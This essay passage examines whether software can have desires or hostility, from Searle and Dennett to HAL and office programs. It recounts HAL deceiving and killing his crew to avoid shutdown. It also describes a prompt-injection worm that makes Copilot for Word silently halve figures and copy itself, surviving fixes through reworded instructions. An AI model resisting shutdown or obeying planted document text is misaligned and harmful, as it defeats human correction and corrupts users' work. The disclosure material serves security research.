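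The two examples also differ in motive. The paperclip machine would get rid of people only because they are in the way, like the builders who flatten the ant colony. The duplicate brain is the harder case for Searle. If the woman hates her neighbour and wants him to suffer, then her duplicate z-hates him. It will look for ways to hurt him, and news of his good luck will spoil its plans. Whether anyone should blame the duplicate or feel sorry for it might depend on whether z-hatred is real hatred, but the neighbour is in danger either way.

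### Wanting as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's material and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what its makers built it to do, as people do with alarm clocks. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as if it had beliefs and desires, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act sensibly on that basis. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires, for people as for anything else, is just a matter of behaving in ways that the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many kinds of situation.

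John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar argument in a 1979 paper on ascribing mental qualities to machines. He wrote that even a thermostat can have beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. Its goal is for the room to be all right. McCarthy preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time, because anyone who starts from a definition of "mind" that includes most of what people have will learn only that machines don't meet it.

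For Searle, a thermostat has beliefs only in a manner of speaking. The lecture notes *Searle: Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* similarly say that a chess computer that "wants to take the bishop" has at most a derivative desire, which depends on the desires of its programmers. This account is harder to apply when the program seems to want its rooks on the c-file. The programmers wanted it to win but may never have thought about rooks on the c-file, so it is unclear whose desire the program's could derive from. A follower of Searle can still say that the program only behaves as if it had a desire about rooks.

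A common test of these ascriptions is whether they predict anything that a description of the thing's design does not. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat does poorly on this test. If someone holds an ice cube against the sensor on a hot day, the heating comes on, as expected if the thermostat mistakenly believes the room is cold. A wiring diagram predicts this too, and also predicts that the thermostat will never open a window, however hot the room gets. McCarthy knew that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He used the example because it is simple enough to show what the ascription involves, and he thought the method most useful for things whose workings people know only in part.

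Attributing desires to AutoCorrect works less well than attributing them to the thermostat, because it leads to wrong predictions. A user who supposes that AutoCorrect wants her spelling to be right will expect it to fix "tEh" and to leave "tow" alone once she has typed it twice, but the version in Word 6 does neither. If she supposes instead that it wants to annoy her, she should expect it to spoil words that are not on its list or to make its changes hard to reverse, and it doesn't do those things either. The five steps in the patent explain all of these cases, so someone who knows them has no need to assume a desire.

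By contrast, assuming a motive does help to predict what a chess program will do. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so no spectator could work out its next move by following the code. But a spectator could often predict the move in a few seconds by assuming that Deep Blue wanted to win and could see the threats on the board. For example, if a pawn attacked its queen, it would move the queen unless it had a better move. The same reasoning works for a rival program with entirely different code, but a description of Deep Blue's design would not help to predict that program's moves.

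Dennett argued that attributing desires to a chess program is more than a convenience. With unlimited time and patience, a person could run Deep Blue's program by hand and predict every move without mentioning a desire, but would miss what two programs have in common when they both save their queens. Whether to call that pattern a "desire" may be partly a choice about words, but the pattern exists, and chess players who ignore it will lose games.

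Dennett's test can also count against attributing malice to a machine. An observer can predict a chess program's moves very well by assuming that it wants to win. Assuming that it also wants to make its opponent miserable doesn't improve the predictions, because the program picks the same moves whoever is playing. Dennett's approach makes it easier than Searle's does for a machine to qualify as wanting things, but a machine doesn't qualify as hating its opponent just because it wins.

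### Fortnow against Yudkowsky and Soares

The same dispute resumed in autumn 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow responded in *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025). According to Fortnow, Yudkowsky and Soares grant in the third chapter that an AI has no wants of its own but say that people can reason about it as though it did. He complained that in the later chapters they then treat the AI as something with preferences that acts in its own interest.

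Fortnow preferred to think of a computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows a list of simple instructions, reads and writes memory, and produces output. Such a device has no desires, but very simple instructions can still lead to behaviour that nobody can foresee. He cited Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, which concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can always determine correctly whether any given program has that property from its code. Fortnow argued that people should not mistake their own failure to understand a program for evidence that the program has desires.

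He was right about that. A printer that stops for no apparent reason is mysterious without being purposeful. But the theorem also gives people a motive for taking the intentional stance, as a reader pointed out in the comments by way of Dennett: when nobody can derive a system's behaviour from its code, predicting it from apparent goals may be the best method available. (Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program. It does not stop anyone from analysing a particular one, and people can analyse AutoCorrect completely.)

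Fortnow also argued that when an AI seems to pursue a goal, this is "a property of its training" and not evidence of independent agency. That explains where the goal came from, but a guard dog's habit of attacking intruders may also come from its training, and the dog is still dangerous to them. Another reader asked why people are so sure that humans have the special agency Fortnow denied to machines. If brains also follow low-level rules, then the fact that a computer follows such rules can't by itself show that it wants nothing.

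On Fortnow's own account, Yudkowsky and Soares do not say that an AI has wants in his sense, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much it explains to say that an AI acts "as though" it wants something. For a chess program, it explains a good deal. Whether it does for the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares depends on how those systems behave, especially whether they find another route to the same outcome when someone blocks the first. Experiments on AI agents can test this. If the agents do find another route, that would support describing them as having goals. It would not yet show that those goals conflict with human ones, which must also be true for the book's warning to hold.

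In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi described AI as "successful agency without intelligence". He thought it equally wrong to expect science-fiction scenarios and to deny that AI has changed how people create and control agency. Fortnow was more worried about people's deliberate misuse and misplaced trust than about machines with hostile aims of their own.

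### What they must say about a plain word processor

All of these writers must conclude that a word processor with no AI in it has no motives, though for different reasons. Searle's reason is that it is not conscious, and Fortnow's is that it only follows instructions. Neither reason depends on what the particular program does.

McCarthy could allow that a spelling checker believes "teh" is a mistake, since the underlining depends on whether a word is on the list, much as a thermostat's heating depends on the temperature. But that belief would be about a string of letters, and attributing beliefs about the writer to the checker wouldn't help anyone predict which words it underlines. By Dennett's test, it isn't useful to attribute any desire to AutoCorrect, let alone a desire for someone to fail. AutoCorrect has no hostile z-desire either, because a z-desire, in Häggström's sense, is a structure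 that steers behaviour, and AutoCorrect contains no structure that steers toward the user's loss.

Yudkowsky and Soares can agree with Searle about a two-column list without weakening their case, because the list doesn't plan and their case concerns machines that plan far better than people do. They would disagree with him about a word processor that did plan. Searle would deny that any program without consciousness had a hostile motive, even one that found a new way to delete a thesis each time its author restored it.

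## Machines that deliberate, in fiction and in office software

A program would have to deliberate to find a new way to delete a thesis each time the user restored it. Deliberating means representing several possible actions and choosing one by comparing their expected results. AutoCorrect does none of this, but novelists and film-makers have imagined machines that do, most famously HAL 9000.

### What HAL has to be able to do

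In Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL controls a spaceship with a crew of five, three of whom are hibernating. When HAL appears to malfunction, the other two, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, shut themselves in a pod where they think he can't hear them and discuss disconnecting him. HAL kills Poole and the three sleepers and tries to kill Bowman, who survives and disconnects him.

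HAL needs several abilities to do all this. First, he must find out about the plan. *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a humorous guide that treats film villains as research problems for computer scientists, explains that he reads the men's lips. When Bowman gives an order to test whether HAL can hear, HAL ignores it so that the men will keep talking, which requires him to predict what Bowman will conclude from his silence.

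HAL must also represent his own future. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, parts of which Dennett (2020) quotes in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, HAL expects disconnection to throw him into "an unimaginable state of unconsciousness". He has to weigh the mission against the crew's lives, and his plan to continue it alone shows that he ranks the mission higher. He can act on that decision because he controls the ship's machinery, including the sleepers' life support and the door that would let Bowman back in. He also thinks ahead. After killing Poole, he expects Bowman to rush out after the body and make a mistake, and Bowman does leave without his helmet. Finally, HAL can justify himself, blaming the apparent malfunction on "human error", though he later admits to some "very poor decisions".

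HAL probably did not hate his users, though people often cite him as the computer that came to do so. In Clarke's novel he sets out to remove the source of his frustrations "without rancor" but also without pity, like a builder who poisons ants to keep them out of his cement. If the astronauts had given up on disconnecting him, he would have had no reason to kill them. His killing of the sleeping crew members is harder to explain because they had plotted nothing, but they would eventually have woken up and might have agreed with Bowman.

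The 1984 sequel, *2010*, blames people for HAL's behavior. According to *2001*, an essay from an online project about computers in film, HAL's creator explains in the sequel that HAL became "paranoid" after the White House's National Security Council gave him contradictory orders. HAL had been told to lie and did not know how. This explanation fits badly with the lip-reading scene, in which he easily deceives Bowman.

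### Dennett on the guilty mind

Dennett first published his essay in the 1990s, in a book about HAL. It begins with a December 1981 report in the Philadelphia Inquirer that a robot had killed a repairman at a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, Japan. The man had entered the robot's workspace without following the instructions for shutting it down, and its malfunctioning arm pushed him against a machine that crushed him. Dennett wondered why a newspaper in Philadelphia would report this, when machines kill workers somewhere every day. He answered that people imagined a robot might have evil intentions and could therefore commit murder.

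English and American law requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, for murder. Under the definition Dennett quotes, this can be a purpose, a belief, or negligence. None requires emotion, and courts don't treat a killer more leniently because he felt nothing. Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could therefore be guilty of murder. Dennett thought many programs already had unemotional purposes and beliefs of this kind.

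Dennett's main example was Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a pawn elsewhere on the board. None of the grandmasters watching would have dared to do this. He credited Deep Blue, not its designers, with the win for the same reason that people credit Kasparov, not his teachers, with his victories.

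Deep Blue still couldn't be guilty of anything. It could only make legal chess moves, so it had no way to do wrong. Dennett also thought it lacked higher-order mental states, which are beliefs and desires about one's own or another's beliefs and desires. Deep Blue did avoid searching the same line of play twice, but its designers had built in that policy. It could not notice a bad habit in its own play and try to drop it. Dennett considered higher-order states necessary for moral responsibility, so a program without them can't deserve blame.

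HAL talks as if he has thoughts about his own mental states. He says he has never seen anything quite like a certain fault before, which means he notices his own surprise. He complains of suspicions about the mission that he can't put out of his mind. He also tells Bowman that he still has "the greatest enthusiasm" for the mission and wants to help, and Dennett found it hard to say whether this was sincere or a desperate ploy. Only something that could mean such a statement could make it insincerely. When a program displays an error message that begins with "Sorry", the program can't be insincere, because it couldn't mean the apology either.

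Dennett then considered how a lawyer might defend HAL. HAL might have been insane, if some fault had unbalanced whatever he has in place of emotions. He might have been brainwashed, if his training had left him unable to respond to reasons. Dennett developed the defence of duress furthest. He argued that Bowman's plan amounted to assault rather than murder, because somebody could have put back the memory units that Bowman removed. But HAL may not have known that, in which case he thought he was defending his life. The duress defence works better for the attacks on Bowman and Poole than for those on the sleepers, who were no immediate threat to him.

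Guilt requires higher-order states, such as beliefs about one's own beliefs, but hostility does not. A dog that attacks the man who used to beat it can want him to suffer without having such beliefs. Likewise, a program might be hostile even if nobody could reasonably blame it. But people who fear that a word processor could turn against its user imagine that it *decides* to act on its ill will. To do that, it would have to compare possible actions, as HAL does and the dog may not.

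Dennett doubted that anyone could program HAL by hand, which he thought would take hundreds of person-centuries. He expected a machine like HAL to need years of learning in a body, and bet on Cog, a humanoid robot that a team at MIT was building. Language models have since learned to write fluent English from text, without a body, but this does not show that they have HAL's other abilities.

### A typewriter, a word processor and a home computer

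In "A Thing About Machines", an episode of *The Twilight Zone* that CBS broadcast on 28 October 1960, the bad-tempered food critic Bartlett Finchley mistreats his appliances and believes that they are conspiring against him. His typewriter starts typing "GET OUT OF HERE FINCHLEY" by itself. A woman on the television repeats the message, and so does the telephone, even though he has torn it out of the wall. Up to this point the machines seem to be trying only to drive him out, but when he runs outside, his car chases him into his swimming pool, where he drowns.

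The episode does not explain how a typewriter could know its owner's name or hear his insults. The narrator closes by suggesting that Finchley may have been deluded and died of a heart attack, in which case the machines did nothing.

Stephen King's "Word Processor of the Gods" appeared in *Playboy* in January 1983 under the title "The Word Processor". The literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum thought it was perhaps the first story to use a word processor as a plot point, according to a Verge report reposted by the forum user mae (2011). The story's hero is Richard Hagstrom, an unhappy writer whose nephew built him a word processor from scavenged parts before dying in a car crash. Hagstrom discovers that what he types or deletes on it changes the world. He deletes his son, so that the boy never existed, and later deletes his wife. As the machine breaks down, he makes the dead nephew his own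 son and the nephew's mother his wife.

King's word processor does more damage than Finchley's typewriter, but it has no will of its own. It is frightening because it does exactly what its user, Hagstrom, tells it to, and all the ill will in the story comes from him. The machine never refuses a command or suggests one, and it does nothing to save itself from burning out.

In the 1984 film *Electric Dreams*, a home computer turns against its owner. Miles Harding, an architect, buys it to help him get organised. At first it is as literal as AutoCorrect, and calls him "Moles" because he mistyped his name when setting it up. It becomes conscious after it overheats and Miles pours champagne over it. The computer, which calls itself Edgar, writes music for Madeline, the cellist who lives upstairs, and grows jealous when Miles takes the credit. Edgar cancels Miles's credit cards, registers him as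 an armed and dangerous criminal, and torments him with his own household gadgets.

None of this could make Madeline love Edgar. He gains nothing from a cancelled credit card except harm to Miles, which makes him a much better example of hostility than HAL. He also has no grudge at the start of the film and only later comes to wish his user ill, which matches the fear that a word processor could turn against its user. He eventually gives up his hostility and accepts that Miles and Madeline love each other. The film offers only the champagne as an explanation for how a home computer acquired such a mind.

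### The same abilities in real office programs

Some real office programs have one or two of HAL's abilities. For example, a bookkeeper whose boss fires her might leave behind a macro that checks each Friday who has opened the accounts and deletes a file if it finds his username. The macro can pick out a particular person and harm him. But it stores his username only as a string of letters to match, and only the bookkeeper wants to hurt him. If the two of them reconciled, the macro would go on deleting files until someone removed it.

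A spreadsheet optimiser, which searches for the values that make some total as large or as small as possible, comes closer to deliberating. Suppose the manager of an all-night petrol station has three employees and wants the cheapest rota for a week, with three eight-hour shifts a day and one person on each. Any of the three could work each of the 21 shifts, so there are 3²¹ possible rotas, or about 10.5 billion. The optimiser works out what a rota would cost, compares it with others, and recommends the cheapest it finds. Unlike AutoCorrect and the bookkeeper's macro, it therefore represents possible actions and chooses between them by their results.

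| HAL's ability | AutoCorrect | The bookkeeper's macro | The rota optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of a threat to himself | No | No | No |
| Represent his own future | No | No | No, it calculates only the cost of rotas |
| Weigh actions by their results | No | No, the bookkeeper did that | Yes, by cost |
| Conceal his purpose | No | The bookkeeper can hide the code | No |
| Act through other systems | No, it changes text | Yes, it deletes files | No, it fills in cells |
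| Justify himself | No | No | It can show the cost of its choice |

The optimiser can also produce a cruel rota. If the manager forgets to limit anyone's hours, the cheapest rota gives all 21 shifts to the lowest-paid employee, who would have to work for 168 hours without a break. This happens because the optimiser minimises only the wage bill, but an employee who saw the rota could easily believe that someone meant him harm.

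Most obviously, the optimiser has no representation of itself. It can change only the cells the manager has told it to change, which contain employees' names. None of the 10.5 billion options is to stop the manager from closing the spreadsheet. More computing power would let the optimiser check more rotas, but would not add that option.

With so many rotas to consider, an optimiser may skip groups of them that look unpromising and so miss the cheapest one. Dennett made the same point about HAL, who describes computers of his type as "foolproof and incapable of error". Dennett thought this claim came close to contradicting itself, because HAL's name in the novel stands for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and heuristic programs save time by taking short cuts that risk error.

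### A test for agents

Searching through options is one sign that a program pursues a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more general test, which defines agents as systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for choosing what to do, if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit passes, because it would choose other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider, even though it stops the water as well as a valve would.

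They worked through the example of a mouse on three squares of ice in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

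and if it heads left, the chance is only 0.30. Now suppose that someone moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability 0.1. Heading left becomes the better choice, with a 0.70 chance of success. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is an agent by this definition, while a clockwork mouse that keeps going right isn't.

The method also separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting its route to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese. The same procedure could, in principle, distinguish opposition from hostility, a difference that the builders' indifference to the ants also illustrates. If HAL knew that his mission would go ahead whether or not the crew survived,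 and still looked for opportunities to kill them, ill will would be a serious possibility.

AutoCorrect fails the test. It changes "teh" to "the", which corrects a typing error, but Teh is also a surname. If an office takes on a client called Ms Teh, AutoCorrect will turn "Dear Ms Teh" into "Dear Ms The", and it will keep doing so even though the change now spoils some of the office's letters. The people who wrote its list of replacements, by contrast, would probably have left that entry out if they had expected most of their customers to write to people called Teh.

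Kenton and colleagues drew the same distinction for a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. They concluded that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent, but the thermostat alone does not. On this view, AutoCorrect gets whatever purpose it seems to have from the people who wrote its table, and the macro gets its apparent spite from the bookkeeper. If deleting the file started to help her boss, say because the office system replaced it with a better copy, she would rewrite the macro, but the macro would not change by itself.

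Newer versions of Word come closer to passing the test because they can add exceptions to their autocorrect list. Their behaviour does depend on how the user reacts to it, but the effect is that they make fewer corrections.

The rota optimiser passes, at least within the spreadsheet. If new wage rates make another rota cheaper, the optimiser will recommend that one when the manager runs it again. But if the lowest-paid employee collapses after three days of continuous work, it will recommend the same rota next week unless someone changes the spreadsheet. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their verdicts depend on which variables an investigator includes, and that other writers expect much more of a goal-directed system, including self-awareness and planning. HAL has both, while the optimiser does at most a little planning.

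The test can reveal an influence on people that a system's designers have overlooked. Some researchers worry that programs that recommend online content will nudge people toward extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward such a program for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would what the program recommended. The program would therefore still influence its users in a goal-directed way.

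The test may miss some enemies because the proofs behind it assume that agents always make the best choice available to them. A person who hates his neighbour but is too stubborn to change a plan that has stopped working might fail the test and still be hostile.

### Could a plan arise by accident?

The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, argued against a much larger version of the idea that a bad enough bug could make a word processor scheme against its user. He thought it very unlikely that a programming error or an unfamiliar input would lead an AI to exterminate humanity. That would take a very complicated plan, with a countermeasure for everything people did to save themselves, and only a tiny fraction of the sequences of actions open to a machine would lead to that result.

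He contrasted such plans with a real accident. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Its software detected her six seconds before the collision but did not recognise her as a person until it was too late, and the human backup driver was not watching the road. In Huemer's words, "It just failed to brake." The car did not pursue her, and the Word fault of 2024 did not involve pursuit either.

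Suppose, for illustration, that a word processor could ruin its user only by taking 20 particular steps in order, and that a faulty program has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 20 is (1/10)²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. A billion faulty computers, each making one attempt per second, would take about 3,000 years on average to succeed once. A harm that needs only one such step would happen in one attempt out of ten, which is why bugs cause many accidents but don't result in long plans against users.

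The calculation applies only if the steps are random. A system built or trained to reach a goal chooses each step because it leads toward that goal. If it gets each step right nine times out of ten, it has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of completing all 20. If it can also detect a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole plan about 82 percent of the time. Deep Blue's wins over Kasparov were long, specific sequences of moves that a program playing at random would almost never have found.

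Huemer wrote in his post that stories of extinction seem to depend on machines having desires in the same sense that people do. A reader replied in the comments, with an argument like Häggström's about z-desires, that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, already aims to win. The reader doubted that the methods behind GPT-4, a language model from 2023, were producing anything close to such an agent. That doubt is less convincing now that companies sell AI agents.

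Huemer's argument is a good one against the idea that a bug could turn AutoCorrect into HAL, but it does not apply to programs that pursue goals. Whether such a program would turn against its user depends on whether its goal conflicts with the user's interests. The ability to carry out a long plan does not make a conflict likely. For example, a program might carry out a 20-step plan to format a bibliography.

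Huemer also argued that people would give themselves large advantages over any intelligent machine they built, much as a prison guard has over a brilliant prisoner. HAL's story partly supports him. *Evil AI @ The Movies* describes HAL's easily accessible off switch as a handicap that his superior planning could not overcome, but Bowman reached it only after HAL had killed the other four members of the crew. Users can also switch off AutoCorrect by clearing a tick box in the options, and none of its five steps stops them.

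## Office software that serves someone other than its user

Microsoft lets users switch off AutoCorrect, but other parts of an office program carry out the wishes of people elsewhere. A program's principal is the party whose instructions or interests it serves, and the person at the keyboard may be wrong to assume that she is the principal. The fired bookkeeper is the principal of the macro that deletes her old boss's files, so the macro can work against him without having a will of its own.

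A program can follow one person's instructions while serving another's interests. Suppose a company makes its staff book hotels through a form that lists only hotels that give the company a discount. The form follows the instructions of the employee who clicks on a hotel, but it serves the company, which chose the options. Identifying a program's principal therefore means asking who can change what the program does, as well as who gains from it. For office software, the principal may be an attacker, the company that made the program, or the employer who pays for it.

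### Documents that take over the word processor

Until the mid-1990s, people could open a document without much worry about viruses, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* explained in September 1995 that viruses had been able to spread only by attaching themselves to files that contained programs. Letters and reports contained only data, but macros removed that protection by putting programs inside documents.

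Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, appeared that year. According to the Finnish security company F-Secure, it ran every time someone opened an infected document. It checked Word's global template, NORMAL.DOT, a file that can hold macros for use in every document. If the template had no macro named "PayLoad" or "FileSaveAs", the virus copied its own macros there and displayed a small box containing the number 1. From then on, when the user chose "Save As", Word ran the virus's macro instead of its own command and infected the saved document. Opening that document on a clean computer infected that computer's template too.

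Concept checked for those two names to avoid infecting the same template twice. It checked only the names, and F-Secure points out that some users may already have had a legitimate macro called FileSaveAs, which would have made them immune by accident.

Concept did little damage, though it made documents harder to save. Its PayLoad macro, where a virus would normally keep its destructive instructions, held only the remark "That's enough to prove my point" and never ran. Its author apparently meant it as a demonstration. A Microsoft manager called the virus "a wake-up call", according to The Christian Science Monitor. By then Microsoft had itself accidentally spread Concept on a CD-ROM that it sent to hardware manufacturers for testing Windows 95. While the virus was running, the Save As command acted on behalf of neither the user nor Microsoft.

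By 1998, there were more than 1,000 variants of macro viruses for Word and other products, according to CERT/CC (1999), a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Melissa, which appeared in March 1999, stood out for how fast it spread. A programmer named David Lee Smith posted it to an internet newsgroup in a Word document that promised passwords to pornographic websites, as HSToday's *An $80 Million Cyber Crime in 1999 Foreshadowed Modern Threats* recounts. When someone opened the document, the macro infected Word, so every document the person later created carried the virus. It also lowered Word's macro security settings. Then it used Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, to send itself to the first 50 addresses in the person's address book, with a message that began "Here is that document you asked for", according to the US Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer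 Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002).

CERT/CC received the first confirmed reports on a Friday, and by Monday Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers. One site reported 32,000 copies in 45 minutes, or about 12 a second. The speed depended on how many recipients opened the attachment. Suppose that one in ten did, and that no two address books overlapped. Each infected computer would then infect five more, and after seven rounds the total would be

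1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5⁷ = 97,656.

If only one recipient in a hundred had opened it, each computer would have infected half a computer on average, and the outbreak would have ended after about two computers. People opened it partly because the message came from someone they knew.

Melissa could also make Word type by itself. The macro inserted a joke about Scrabble from *The Simpsons* into the open document if it ran when the minute of the hour matched the day of the month. A user who saw the words appear might well have thought of Finchley's typewriter, and she would have been right that they expressed somebody's intentions. The intentions were Smith's, though, and he had probably never heard of her. The macro used the first 50 addresses only because they came first, so most of its victims were harmed without being singled out. Police arrested Smith within a week, and he later went to prison.

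Word had not malfunctioned. CERT/CC's advisory noted that Melissa was not known to exploit any new vulnerability and that it needed a person to open the document. A macro runs with the user's authority, so Word will let it change a security setting or send a message just as she could. Microsoft's defence at the time was a warning that appeared if the user had ticked the right option. It told her that a document contained macros and let her stop them from running, as CERT/CC explained in its answers to common questions. Microsoft (1999) also told people to delete the message unopened. Both measures relied on people being suspicious of a document they were expecting from a friend.

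In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros by default in files from the internet. It paused the change that summer after customers complained, then resumed it. Blocking works better than a warning because it doesn't rely on the user to make the right choice. It is possible only because a macro is a separate part of the file, so Word can find the macro and block it while still showing the text.

### A worm without a macro

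In 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that a Word document can take over office software without containing a macro. He used prompt injection, which means placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as if it came from the user. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) quotes his summary of the attack. An attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as source material in Copilot for Word. Copilot may treat the instructions as part of the user's request and alter the document it is drafting. It may also copy them into the new document, which can then spread the attack without the original file. Willison had seen hidden instructions in documents before, but none designed to copy themselves.

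In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report and put the worm's instructions into the finished file, without mentioning either change to the user, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. Suppose a company's real revenue was £8 million. An employee drafts a summary from an infected report, a colleague drafts a briefing from the summary, and a third person drafts a speech from the briefing. If each draft halved the figure again, the speech would give £1 million. Someone would probably notice that, but they might miss a single halving of a less familiar number. An employee doesn't have to choose the infected document, because Copilot can find it while searching her online storage for relevant files, as iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports.

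Måløy reported the behaviour to Microsoft on 6 March, and the company confirmed it on 31 March. In early April it released a new version of the editing feature that blocked his original wording, but he got through with different wording the same week. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the language model behind Copilot for Word to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Måløy defeated that fix by the next day, using the newer GPT-5.6. He offered the company two more weeks, then published on 28 July, 144 days after his first report. Researchers usually wait 90 days. He described the mechanism but withheld his exact wording, reasoning that organisations could take precautions if they knew of the risk and would be just as exposed if he kept quiet.

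Microsoft said that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) quotes Måløy as writing that the attack still worked with all the fixes in place. Both statements can be true because the fixes blocked the particular instructions he had sent in, but he had also reported the general weakness that text in a source document can steer what Copilot writes. Microsoft said it keeps strengthening several layers of safeguards, but according to TechRadar it gave no timeline for a complete fix. It advised customers to be careful with content from unknown sources and to review what the AI writes before using or sharing it.

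The weakness is hard to remove because a language model has nothing like the boundary between a document's text and its macros. The user's request, Microsoft's standing instructions and the source document all reach the model as text in a single sequence. The model has to read a passage to judge whether it is an attack, and by then the passage has already affected the judgement. As Måløy puts it, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". A separate program that checks documents first would face the same difficulty, since it would need to be roughly as capable as the model it protects to recognise a subtle attack. Microsoft cannot tell Copilot to ignore source documents, because people use it to draft from them.

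Nothing in the demonstration suggests that Copilot aimed to harm its user, and an attacker who wanted the figures doubled could have asked for that instead. Måløy did all the searching for new routes. Each time Microsoft blocked the attack, he found another wording, and Copilot followed whatever wording reached it.

Måløy had found other flaws in Copilot earlier in the year. One let a malicious web page plant a false memory that persisted across the victim's sessions until she deleted it. Another let outside emails change the meeting times in a daily summary or slip internal material into a reply to the attacker. Other researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that could make Copilot leak data, which Microsoft said it had fixed before it affected any customers (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 the company patched three similar flaws, and the researchers who found them saw no evidence of their use in real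 attacks, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

So far the record is mostly demonstrations, whereas Melissa infected a hundred thousand computers in a weekend. That is only some comfort, because Concept was also close to a demonstration, and Melissa came less than four years later. Copilot had 30 million paid seats by the time of Måløy's disclosure (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*), which gives a real attacker plenty of targets. But the Word worm spreads only when someone uses an infected document to draft another one with Copilot, so it would probably spread much more slowly than a virus that mails itself to 50 people.

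### What the maker can do after the sale

The company that makes a program often already has the control that an attacker would have to gain by tricking a user or a program. In July 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* that customers had bought for the Kindle, its electronic reader. It had learned that the company selling them didn't hold the American rights, and it refunded the price. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student who lost his copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, still had the notes he had made for school, but they referred to passages he could no longer look up in it.

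Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised and called the company's solution stupid. Gawronski sued. Amazon kept the ability to delete books remotely, but agreed in the settlement not to use it on American customers' books except in certain circumstances, such as when a court ordered it or a file contained harmful code.

Like the maker of the Kindle, the maker of a word processor that updates itself over the internet can add, remove or change features remotely. In a mild case, a user opens the program on Monday and can't find a button that was there on Friday.

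The free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in the 1980s, objects to this arrangement. "Free" here refers to freedom, not price: the movement holds that people should be able to run a program as they wish, study and change its source code, and pass on copies with or without their changes. Most commercial office software is proprietary, meaning that its owner forbids some or all of this. Stallman argues that when users don't control a program, its developer controls them through it. He considers this unjust even if the developer has never abused that power.

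Kindle owners couldn't remove the part of the software that let Amazon delete their books, and most didn't know it was there. With the source code and the right to change it, they could have taken it out or paid a programmer to do so.

Security updates are a difficulty for this view because they use the same power. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, it told Fortune that "no customer action is required". A company that can repair a program without its users can also change it without them, and most people are glad of the repairs. Microsoft also automatically sent every customer the fix for the false memories, one of Måløy's earlier findings. But its fix for another, the Outlook flaw, works only if an organisation has turned on a particular setting, according to iTnews, so a small firm whose administrator never hears of the setting stays exposed. An infected computer can also harm other people,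 as those infected with Melissa did, which is a reason not to leave every update to its owner.

Still, this argument supports updates more than it supports control by one company. Free programs get security updates too, and their users can read a change before accepting it or choose a supplier they trust to read it for them. Few users will read source code, so most must trust somebody whichever kind of program they have. Users of a free program can change whom they trust without changing programs. Someone who dislikes what Microsoft does to Word can switch to another word processor, but she can't hire another company to maintain Word.

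Makers also reply that users consent when they install the program, by accepting a licence that usually permits updates. This is a reasonable answer when users would expect the change, but a customer who agrees to security fixes has not obviously agreed to let the company delete her book. The argument failed for Amazon in 2009 because the Kindle's terms gave customers the right to keep a permanent copy of what they bought. It is also weak when refusing would mean giving up a program that an office depends on, or when the licence permits such broad changes that nobody could have known what they were accepting.

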